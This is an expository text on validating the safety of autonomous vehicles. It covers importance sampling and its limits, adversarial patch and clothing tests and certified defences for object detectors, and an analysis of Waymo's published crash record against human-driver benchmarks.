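A simulated drive consists of many small decisions by other drivers, and the drive's weight is the product of the weights of those decisions. If every car behaved unusually at every moment, the product would vary so much that the estimate would be useless. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) therefore let the other cars drive normally except for occasional hostile manoeuvres, so most decisions have a weight of 1.

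Deciding when to make such a manoeuvre is the hard part. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) describes training a neural network to do this. Most moments in traffic carry no risk of a crash and are useless for training, so the researchers removed them from the training data, which in one experiment eliminated 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data failed to learn.

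Plain simulation of a two-lane highway, with 400 metres of driving per test, needed 190 million tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. Simulation with the trained traffic needed about 91,000, roughly 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, the trained traffic reduced the number of tests from 1.7 million to 1,800.

Feng and colleagues checked the highway estimate against 234 million tests in plain simulation, a much larger check than the one for I-80. The trained traffic caused a crash in about one test in 300, and after weighting, the crash rates agreed with those from plain simulation within the precision of the study. But at the measured rate of 0.158 crashes per million tests, plain simulation produced only about 37 crashes, enough to determine the true rate to within about 16%, and the rate of each type of crash less precisely.

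The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while plain testing would have needed more than 20 million on each. The study varied road layouts and the movement of other vehicles but not the weather, so it tested driving decisions more than perception.

Such large gains are not typical. A presentation by Arief (2025), *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, reports that an earlier method cut the number of runs by a factor of 4.1 on eight standard driving scenarios. It also describes newer work that uses generative networks, including diffusion models like those that produce images, to generate candidate failure scenarios. Arief still calls problems with many variables a major challenge.

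### Missing a way of failing

Suppose one number describes the brightness of a scene, and it follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A detector fails above 5 (glare) and below −4 (darkness). The tester knows only about the glare failures and therefore centres the test scenes on 5, with the same standard deviation.

After 10,000 runs, the weighted estimate will be about 0.29 failures per million, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.27 to 0.30. The true rate is 32 per million, more than 100 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from darkness. A dark enough scene is nine standard deviations from the centre of the test, so the tester will never see one. The estimate is still correct on average over unlimited tests, because one dark scene would carry a weight of about 100 trillion. The interval is narrow because it reflects only the variation among the completed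 runs.

Arief, Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020). The cross-entropy method can have the same problem if its family of distributions is too simple to cover several separate failure regions. Splitting can have it too if the copied scenarios do not spread between those regions.

Feng and colleagues saw this in practice when they tried a version of their training in which the network learned from traffic that it was itself controlling. Crashes became much more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They could detect the error because they had a plain simulation result for comparison, which nobody would have for a system that fails once in a billion runs.

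### Guarantees against underestimation

One answer is to estimate an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. Arief and colleagues first run a batch of scenarios and train a neural network to separate failures from safe runs. They then enlarge the predicted failure region until it includes every scenario they cannot prove safe. They find the most likely scenario in each part of the enlarged region, such as brightness 5 and brightness −4 in the example, and sample around all of them. This gives an estimate of the enlarged region's probability, which is at least as high as the true failure probability.

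The proof that a scenario is safe assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that making a failing scenario more severe in any respect never makes it safe. Under this assumption, a car that avoids a collision when the vehicle ahead brakes hard at 20 metres must also avoid one when that vehicle brakes more gently at 30 metres.

This assumption is plausible for braking but much less so for perception. Brightness violates it, since both too much and too little cause failures. A tester who knew this could treat glare and darkness as separate variables, but a network may also misread a sign at one angle and read it correctly at a steeper one. The method also requires a known operating distribution in which extreme values are very rare. In the 2025 presentation, Arief adds that the overestimate becomes loose when there are many variables, and that it may be hard to guarantee that the region encloses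 all the failures.

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (April 2026), Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues start with a set of conditions that a simplified model predicts to be safe, and look for failures inside it with a more realistic simulator. A statistical model predicts where the boundary between safe and failing conditions lies and selects new tests near it. The researchers then draw a simple shape around the predicted failures, but it doesn't need to enclose every failure.

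They take a share α of the final test from inside that shape and the rest from ordinary operation. Such a mixture limits every weight to at most 1/(1 − α), so no single unexpected failure can overwhelm the estimate. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α)),

where Z is the weighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results. The bound holds even if the shape misses some failures, because the ordinary part of the test can still find them.

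That protection requires many runs. At 95% confidence with α = 0.5, the last term alone is about 17/N, so a ceiling of one in a million takes more than 17 million runs. A plain test with no failures needs three million. The formula can probably be tightened, but any sampler would still have to rely mainly on ordinary runs to find a failure region that its search missed. If that region accounts for one ordinary scenario in a million, a 95% chance of finding it takes about three million ordinary runs.

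The method helps more when the tester wants a ceiling close to the true rate. In a simulated drone flight with a failure rate of about 1.37%, a million runs with the method gave a ceiling of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain simulation, even though the shape missed some failures. The failure rate in the other example, a car braking behind another, was 0.845%, and Dietrich and colleagues have not yet tried the method on failures as rare as one in a million.

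### Errors that more runs do not reduce

All these methods reduce sampling error, the error due to chance in which cases are drawn. In the fog example, increasing the test from 200,000 runs to 20 million reduces the standard error from 10% to 1%. But if fog is three times as common as the tester assumed, the true failure rate is three in a million, and the longer test still gives an estimate of about one in a million. If the simulated fog is also too thin, and the detector misses one pedestrian in 100 in real fog instead of one in 1,000, the true rate is 30 in a million.

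If the assumed frequencies of the conditions are wrong, the tester can reweight the results for each condition without new runs, but has to find the right frequencies first. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes reproducing such frequencies, including those of rare dangerous events, as a long-standing problem.

In the I-80 study, the other drivers' behaviour came from data, but the researchers set the starting speeds and positions. Every car started at 10 to 20 metres per second, so no run began with a broken-down car standing in the lane. Importance sampling could not show how the programs would handle one, because it only raises the frequency of events that can already occur in the assumed traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the failure probability is meaningful only if the ordinary distribution can be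 estimated, but note that the search can still find dangerous scenarios when the distribution is wrong.

Using recorded traffic avoids some of these assumptions. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticise simulated traffic that follows overly simple rules in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*. They select 118 weighted cases from 55,920 ordinary driving segments and 90 crashes in a large American study. The cases cover unusual situations while matching the overall mix, and testers can recreate them in a simulator or on a track. But all the drivers were human, and the researchers excluded single-vehicle crashes, so the 118 cases may not include a situation that is easy for people but confuses a camera.

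In targeting, decoys may have no stable frequency to estimate, because the opponent decides how many to put out. A simulation can still estimate how often the recogniser fails on each kind of simulated decoy, which is more useful than an overall failure rate based on a guess about how common each kind is.

Errors in the simulator are harder to detect. The driving studies compared weighted runs with plain runs of the same simulator, so if its fog is too thin, both will be wrong by the same amount. Feng and colleagues argue that their simulated traffic represents the real world because it comes entirely from real driving data. Those data support the simulated behaviour of other cars, but not how a scene looks to a camera. Even their track tests used virtual vehicles. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between simulated and real conditions could lead to overconfidence in the tested system.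 DNV, which employs one of the developers of the April 2026 method, likewise says in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the method's guarantee depends on a sufficiently realistic simulator and the right operating distribution.

To check the simulator, testers would have to compare the detector's failures in simulated and real scenes of the same kind. This takes less driving than a full road test. In the fog example, about 3,000 independent real approaches in fog without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most one foggy pedestrian in 1,000. If weather records confirm that fog occurs on one approach in 1,000, fog contributes at most one failure in a million approaches. Showing the same thing by driving in the usual mix of weather would take three million approaches. Testers would have to repeat the check for darkness, glare and every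 other condition that matters, and it would not cover conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

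## Testing by deliberate attack

The weights in importance sampling depend on how often each condition occurs, but an opponent can choose the conditions and will choose those in which the system does worst. Adversarial testing is a search for inputs or situations that make the system fail, intended to find the worst conditions before an opponent does.

### Average and worst case

Suppose an army can paint or cover its trucks in ten ways. A recogniser overlooks 0.1% of the trucks in nine of these conditions and 40% in the tenth. If all ten are equally common, its failure probability is

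(9 × 0.1% + 40%) / 10 = 4.1%.

An army that knows about the tenth condition will use it for every truck, and the recogniser will then miss 40% of them. If condition c has failure rate f(c) and makes up a share P(c) of encounters, a random test estimates the average failure rate, Σ P(c) f(c), but an opponent who chooses the condition can obtain the largest f(c). A weakness that was rare in the test is therefore as useful to the opponent as a common one with the same failure rate.

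Random tests also tend to miss rare weaknesses. If only one truck in 1,000 were in the tenth condition, the average error rate would be 0.14%, and the recogniser would have a 66% chance of passing the 299-encounter test for a 1% limit. The error rate would still be 40% if the opponent always used the tenth condition.

To limit the worst case, the tester must bound every condition separately. As with tests of successive versions, the permitted 5% risk must be divided, which leaves 0.5% for each of the ten ceilings. Each condition then needs ln(0.005)/ln(0.99), or 528, failure-free encounters, for a total of 5,280, compared with 299 for the average. A tester who claims only that all ten conditions are within 1%, and drops the claim after any failure, needs 299 per condition, or 2,990 in all. This is enough because the tester can make the claim wrongly only if a condition above 1% passes its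 own test, which has less than a 5% chance of happening.

Both calculations need a complete list of conditions. The number of possible printed patterns of 160 by 160 pixels has about 185,000 digits. Nobody can test them all, so testers and opponents both have to search.

### What a search can establish

Suppose testers find a pattern that hides a truck in 40 of 100 fresh, independent encounters. Because an opponent could use the same pattern, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the worst-case failure rate is at least about 32%. The encounters must be fresh because a pattern chosen for its success in earlier trials will seem more effective in those trials than it is. The test does not measure how often opponents will use the pattern.

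An unsuccessful search establishes much less. Suppose a team makes 1,000 patterns by its usual method, tries each one once, and never fools the recogniser. By the rule of three, the team can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the patterns it would make this way succeed. That bound does not apply to patterns that another team makes by a better method. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, observe that such a test usually shows only that a specific attack found nothing, and that stronger attacks later broke many of the defences that had passed.

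Failed attacks are some evidence of safety if the testers were more capable than the expected opponent. The evidence is stronger if they have broken similar systems with the same method, because a method that has never broken anything may be weak.

### Printed patterns and current detectors

A physical attack changes the object in front of the camera, for example with a printed patch or shirt that makes a detector overlook the person wearing it. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested how vulnerable six current object detectors and five current compact vision-language models are to such patches. The vision-language models draw a box around whatever a written request names.

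The researchers had full access to each model and computed a separate patch for it. They pasted the patch digitally over the middle of each person. They counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size, which excluded failures caused only by covering part of the body. The patches defeated the detectors in 18.2% to 78.3% of these images and the vision-language models in 9.2% to 57.7%.

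Some test images showed people in shirts that earlier researchers had designed to fool older detectors. All eleven current models found at least 95% of these people, so a tester who tested only with the old shirts would have concluded that the threat had passed. On the same 41 images, the new patches defeated three of the models every time.

Many of the attacked models returned no box. Others drew a normal-looking box in the wrong place, which Liang and colleagues consider more dangerous because the software that receives it has no sign of an error. On images from a moving car, the attack's success rate fell from 65% to 39% against one detector but rose from 78% to 86% against another. Since nobody printed the patches, the study does not show how much of their effect would remain under real lighting and on creased cloth.

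### Defences that failed a second test

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, did print their patterns. They made shirts and trousers, filmed two people turning in a circle, and counted the frames in which a detector failed to find the wearer. They tested the detector alone and with each of nine published defences. The table gives the share of frames in which the clothes worked, for four of the defences:

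| Defence | Clothes aimed at the undefended detector | Clothes aimed at the adversarially trained detector | Clothes aimed at three versions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 68% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 77% | 65% |
| Clipping of unusually strong signals in the network | 95% | 47% | 98% |
| Filtering of suspiciously busy image areas | 25% | 51% | 70% |
| Finding and removing patches | 96% | 68% | 96% |

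Adversarial training means training the network on images that someone has altered to fool it. A detector trained this way failed 5% of the time against clothes designed to fool the undefended detector, but 77% of the time against clothes designed to fool the trained detector itself. A buyer can use only the second figure to estimate how the detector will perform against an opponent who knows about the defence.

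A single outfit, designed to attack three versions of the detector at once, defeated all nine defences in at least 65% of frames. The test had only two wearers and many similar frames from each video, so these percentages cannot be used to estimate precisely how often the defences would fail with other people and places, but they do show that the defences can fail badly.

Patch size also mattered. Against patches of the usual size, one defence kept the detector's average precision above 53, compared with 37 for the undefended detector. Average precision is a score out of 100 that reflects both missed people and false alarms. The defence lost its advantage when Zhang and colleagues made the patches one and a half times as large and aimed them at the defended detector.

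A larger comparison found more favourable results for some defences. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, combined 13 attack methods with 11 detectors to produce 94,000 images. The average precision for detecting people was 31 without a defence and 77 with the best one. The defences that did well on digital images generally also did well on 540 frames with printed patches.

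Zheng and colleagues also tried attacks designed with full knowledge of each defence, and many of the defences failed. One defence that held up relatively well takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car. They attribute its resistance to a complex model that makes it hard to calculate an effective patch. A better search method might overcome that difficulty.

Newer defences may do better. *PBCAT* (2025) reports that a detector trained with a new form of adversarial training withstood strong attacks aimed at it. It also found people wearing adversarial clothes in most frames of four videos. But the videos came from earlier research, so nobody had designed those clothes to defeat this detector.

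### Fooling a whole car

An attack that fools a detector in single images may still fail against a car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods of altering a stop or speed limit sign so that a detector overlooks it. Because the cars' software was hidden from them, they designed the altered signs using two publicly available detectors. They then drove each car past each sign three times.

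The attacks never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector, and worked all three times in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one laboratory model to another.

The laboratory figures did not predict which attacks would work. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car and came from methods with reported transfer rates of 19% and 46%. The method with a reported rate of 90% failed on every car. Each of the 28 failures also rules out little, because an attack that fails all three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. All the tests took place at 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park.

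Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for the low success rate. Three of the four cars stored a sign after it had been visible for only one second, and kept it in memory until they passed its position, even if that was a minute later. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each of 20 such moments, it hides the sign on only 12% of approaches.

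The same memory makes it easier to trick the car into detecting a sign that doesn't exist, since one false detection is enough. If successive moments were independent, an attack that works 10% of the time at each moment would succeed on 88% of approaches. They are not really independent, so the contrast would be smaller in practice. Even so, when Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, although the attacker had full access to the detector.

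### Randomised smoothing

For a limited class of attacks, a proof can replace the search. Cohen and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which works with any image classifier f. An image x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The method makes many copies of x, adds random noise to every number, and classifies each copy with f. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f assigns most often.

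Let δ be an opponent's change to the image and ‖δ‖ its size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The proof finds how large ‖δ‖ can be before the smoothed answer could change:

1. Suppose f returns class A for a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than half. The opponent's change moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. The smoothed answer stays the same if f still returns A for more than half of the moved cloud.
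2. Nobody knows for which images f returns A, so the proof assumes the worst. Of all regions that contain a share p of the original cloud, it takes the one that contains the smallest share of the moved cloud.
3. To build that region, one collects the points where the moved cloud is thinnest compared with the original. The ratio between the two clouds depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
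4. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For the region to contain a share p of the original cloud, its boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
5. The change brings the centre closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the region contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the moved cloud. This is more than half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is therefore

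R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The tester can put a lower bound on p with the formula for failure-free tests. If the classifier assigns all n noisy copies the same class, p is at least α^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.99993 and R is about 3.8σ. The formula's assumptions hold here because a computer draws the noise independently from a known distribution. But the radius grows very slowly with the number of copies. About 24 million copies would have to agree to reach 5σ.

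Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a change of size 1 could take one value from 0 to 1 or alter a thousand values by about 0.03 each. The researchers could certify a correct answer for 49% of the test images against changes of size up to 0.5, and for 12% against changes up to 3. The noise also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, to 67% for the classifier used against the smaller changes and 44% for the one used against the larger changes.

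Within its radius, the certificate covers every change to that image, including changes made by an opponent who knows the network fully or by a method not yet invented. A failed search for attacks cannot establish this. But the radius is far too small for the patches and clothes in the detector experiments. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 colour values, and changing each by half its range is a change of size 43, but the largest radius with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies is 1.9.

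The certificate also does not cover objects that were not in the image, such as a decoy placed beside a real tank. It guarantees that the answer will not change, but the answer may already be wrong. Each certificate applies to only one image, so the 49% is still an average over a set of test images.

### Certificates for detectors

A detector has to locate each object as well as classify it. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, extended smoothing to detection by taking the median of each box coordinate over the noisy copies, because a few extreme values can shift an average a long way but hardly affect a median. The certificate limits how far the box can move and guarantees that its label stays the same. Their illustrations use image changes of size up to 0.36. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that each smoothed detection took 2,000 runs of the detector, which would mean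 60,000 runs per second for a camera taking 30 images per second.

Formal verification calculates the full range of outputs that a set of allowed input changes can produce, without sampling. *VerifIoU* (2024) applied this to the box a detector draws around an airport runway. It left standard detectors such as YOLO, and the step that removes duplicate boxes, to future work. According to *LipSSD*, researchers later certified a runway detector on 128-by-128-pixel images. The object detection task in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used a simplified YOLO network on 52-by-52-pixel images. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) points out that for learned detectors, such methods can verify only local robustness, meaning stability around a given image.

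Patches need another kind of certificate because they can change a small area of the image by any amount. One approach covers different parts of the image in turn. If a patch fits under the cover, at least one version of the image is free of it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) credits a method called DetectorGuard with the first provable protection against patches that hide objects, with a loss of less than 1% in performance on unaltered images.

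Zheng and colleagues compared DetectorGuard and a later certified method, ObjectSeeker, with uncertified defences on images containing one or two patches. The certified methods had average precision scores of 68 to 71, the best uncertified defences 84 to 87, and undefended detectors 30 to 44. A buyer therefore has to choose between a guarantee and better results against known attacks. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the number and size of the patches, and the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

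Some certificates guarantee only a warning. The method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) guarantees that, for certain images, the system will detect every patch that could cause harm. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first method using covers to certify that a deployed system recovers the right answer from an image that already carries a patch.

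### How limited is the opponent?

Developers can reply that most of these experiments assume the attacker has far too much access and expertise. A vandal doesn't have the network's internal values, and a militia may not have anyone who could use them. The results for commercial cars support this reply, as does the adversarially trained detector's 5% failure rate against clothes designed to fool a different version of it.

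Attacks sometimes work without knowledge of the target system's internals. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving, although the researchers had no access to its software. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), patches made with two detectors also greatly reduced the performance of others. *ColorFD* (2026) attacks the detection of aircraft in overhead images. It matched or exceeded leading full-access methods without using the detector's internals, but its physical test used coloured paper in a controlled setup.

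Zhang and colleagues designed clothes to defeat three versions of one detector. In 70% to 96% of frames, the clothes also defeated seven defences that the team had not used in the design. All seven protected the same underlying detector, so the result applies when the defence is secret but the detector is not. Many products build on publicly available networks, and an opponent may guess which one a product uses.

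An opponent can also learn by trial and error. In the example of the ten ways to cover a truck, an army that tried each way ten times would have a 99% chance of seeing the 40% weakness at least once. This takes 100 attempts, compared with the tester's 5,280, because finding one large weakness is much easier than ruling out small ones everywhere. But the army has to see which trucks the recogniser overlooked, and it may lose a truck in each failed attempt.

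A claim that depends on a limited opponent should therefore state the limits, much as an operational design domain states the permitted weather, and give evidence for each:

- **Access.** The developer needs to know who holds copies of the network and whether an opponent could buy or capture one. Secrecy is hard to defend for a car on public sale, since anyone can buy one and test signs on it for months.
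- **Feedback.** Records should show how many attempts an opponent could make before the owner noticed, and whether the opponent could see the results.
- **Means.** A limit on patch size needs a reason, such as a physical constraint or trials in which guards reliably noticed anything larger. Clothes can cover most of a person without attracting attention.

A lack of past attacks is weak evidence for any of these limits, because opponents have little reason to attack a system before it matters to them. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a finished test cannot bound the harm from an opponent who later changes behavior. This gap remains even when the limits on an opponent's knowledge and means are accurate, and only measures taken after approval can close it.

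Testers can measure how much a safety claim depends on its assumed limits on attackers by using two teams, one with only the means the claim allows and one with full access. If the system fails 5% of the time against the restricted team and 77% against the other, as the adversarially trained detector did with the two sets of clothes, its safety depends mainly on keeping the network secret.

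## The crash record of driverless cars

Robotaxis have driven far enough on public roads for a direct comparison with human drivers. Waymo has the largest published record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

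On its safety page, Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences on that page.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
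| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

The last row depends on only three crashes, so its 95% Poisson interval runs from about 85% to 99% fewer crashes. The previous update, Waymo (2026), covered 220 million miles to the end of March and gave almost the same results (94% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer of the other two kinds). The June figures are the latest Waymo has published.

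The difference varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, the numbers are 88 and 169. All these figures include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

### How the benchmark is built

The result depends as much on the human figure as on Waymo's own. Waymo builds its benchmark for injury crashes in these steps:

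1. Take police-reported crashes and total miles driven from state records for the counties where Waymo operates. Keep only passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways, where Waymo has too few miles for a comparison.
2. Count the vehicles that crashed, not the crashes. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. American drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet's own crash count corresponds to the second figure, so comparing it with the first would make an average fleet look 78% worse than human drivers.
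3. Adjust for location. Divide each area into small cells and weight the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. This is the same reweighting that a tester can use when a recogniser moves to a region with more night driving.
4. Correct for unreported crashes. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so the reported rate has to be divided by 0.68.

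The benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Waymo's count comes from the crash reports that operators must file with NHTSA and includes any crash in which someone inside or outside the robotaxi claims an injury. It excludes crashes in which the Waymo was legally parked or nothing touched it, because police records don't include such vehicles either.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes, compared with 82% with it. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons somewhat less favorable to its cars. It also concedes that a national estimate of underreporting may not be accurate for every city.

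The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, used traffic data to add this adjustment for Waymo's first 127 million miles. Humans driving in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo would have had 1.4 to 1.7 times the average crash rate. Compared with this adjusted benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes (interval 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer serious or fatal ones (78% to 100%). Leaving out the time of day therefore doesn't seem to bias the standard benchmark in Waymo's favor.

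### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of robotaxi and human crashes in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It removed the robotaxi crashes that a human driver would not have reported, whereas Waymo's method adds unreported crashes to the human total.

The researchers started with the federal crash reports from all operators from July 2021 to December 2024. After merging duplicates and dropping cases such as crashes in car parks, they were left with 736 crashes. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo without a human driver.

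Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends heavily on the authors' judgement of which crashes people would report. Waymo filed 372 reports of driverless crashes in the final sample, while human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over the same distance. Counting all of Waymo's reports would therefore put its rate about 80% above the human one. The authors dismissed 308 of them, and 139 of those dismissals would have to be wrong for Waymo's rate to equal the human rate. That seems unlikely, especially as they included every "maybe" in Waymo's total.

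Results for single cities are less certain. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers (Carrier Management (2026) gives 4%). This is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the Poisson interval shows that the true rate could have been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

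San Francisco shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. The table gives the human rate of injury crashes per million miles in both studies. The middle column leaves out Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, so it can be compared with the police-reported rates that Teoh and colleagues used.

| Area | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | Insurers' study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
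| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two sources nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco they differ by a factor of 3.6. Waymo weights its figure toward the streets where its cars drive. The insurers' figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. Waymo's benchmark probably represents the streets its cars use better, but its 90% reduction for San Francisco depends heavily on the weighting.

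Waymo's cars have about 53% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark even in a comparison that deliberately favours human drivers. This comparison applies the insurers' human rates to Waymo's miles in these four areas, omits the correction for unreported crashes, and still counts every injury claimed against Waymo. Changing the benchmark therefore changes the size of Waymo's advantage but does not reverse it.

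### Objections to the comparison

Citywide injury and death totals are weak evidence about Waymo's safety because its cars drive such a small share of the miles. Critics point out that streets have not become safer where Waymo operates. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, while deaths went from 26 to 27. But in 2024 Waymo's cars drove 13.5 million miles in San Francisco, while human drivers covered about 10.5 billion miles on ordinary roads in the wider urban area. Even if Waymo's share of traffic was several times higher in the city itself than in the wider area, eliminating all its crashes would hardly have changed the totals.

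Streetsblog also objects that the crash figures are the company's own. The law requires operators to report their crashes, and the insurers classified them independently, but both studies rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Waymo would have had to overstate that mileage about threefold for its true crash rate to equal the human rate in the insurers' study. Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. A study cited by Waymo, and led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for human drivers of recent cars. The second figure suggests that Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from having newer vehicles.

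Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures. A human-driven car always has somebody in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the insurers' crashes had no occupants. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses federal reports from all operators to estimate the effect. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes, compared with 66% of the human ones. Among driverless crashes with people in the robotaxi, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

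A rough correction is to assume that all of Waymo's crashes caused injuries as often as those with passengers aboard. This lowers the insurers' estimated reduction in injury crashes from 81% to about 70%, close to their 68% estimate for crashes of all severities. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the car, and its 82% reduction in airbag crashes supports the view that most of the benefit is real. Empty cars also benefit the public because they have no occupants to injure, unless robotaxis add so many empty trips that total crashes rise.

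The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating this average does not make a system "safe". Waymo answers that it aims to measure the effect of replacing present-day driving, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. The record therefore supports a comparison with average drivers but not with careful ones.

Robotaxis may also cause crashes by driving in ways that surprise other people. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, often while it was waiting at a light or stop sign. The reviewers thought Waymo could not have avoided most of the 78 crashes, but they found a few in which it may have braked for no good reason.

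The insurers' figures suggest that such braking has not made rear-end collisions more common overall. Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower than that of human drivers, although the uncertainty interval narrowly includes no difference. Its rate of hitting the vehicle in front was 91% lower, but this is based on only two crashes. These classifications depend partly on the operators' descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi was the striking vehicle, but the model's output identified it as such in only 7. Jang suspects that the operators' framing influenced the output, and human readers could be misled in the same way.

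### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a fatality rate because it says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. They have driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show that driverless cars match the human death rate, but that calculation applies only if nobody dies over that distance.

Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo vehicles by late August 2026, none of them judged to be Waymo's fault:

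- On 19 January 2025 in San Francisco, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The date and place come from the incident tracker Humanoid Liability.
- On 14 September 2025 in Tempe, near Phoenix, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, according to the company. Another car then struck and killed the rider and drove away, as Boing Boing (2025) reports.
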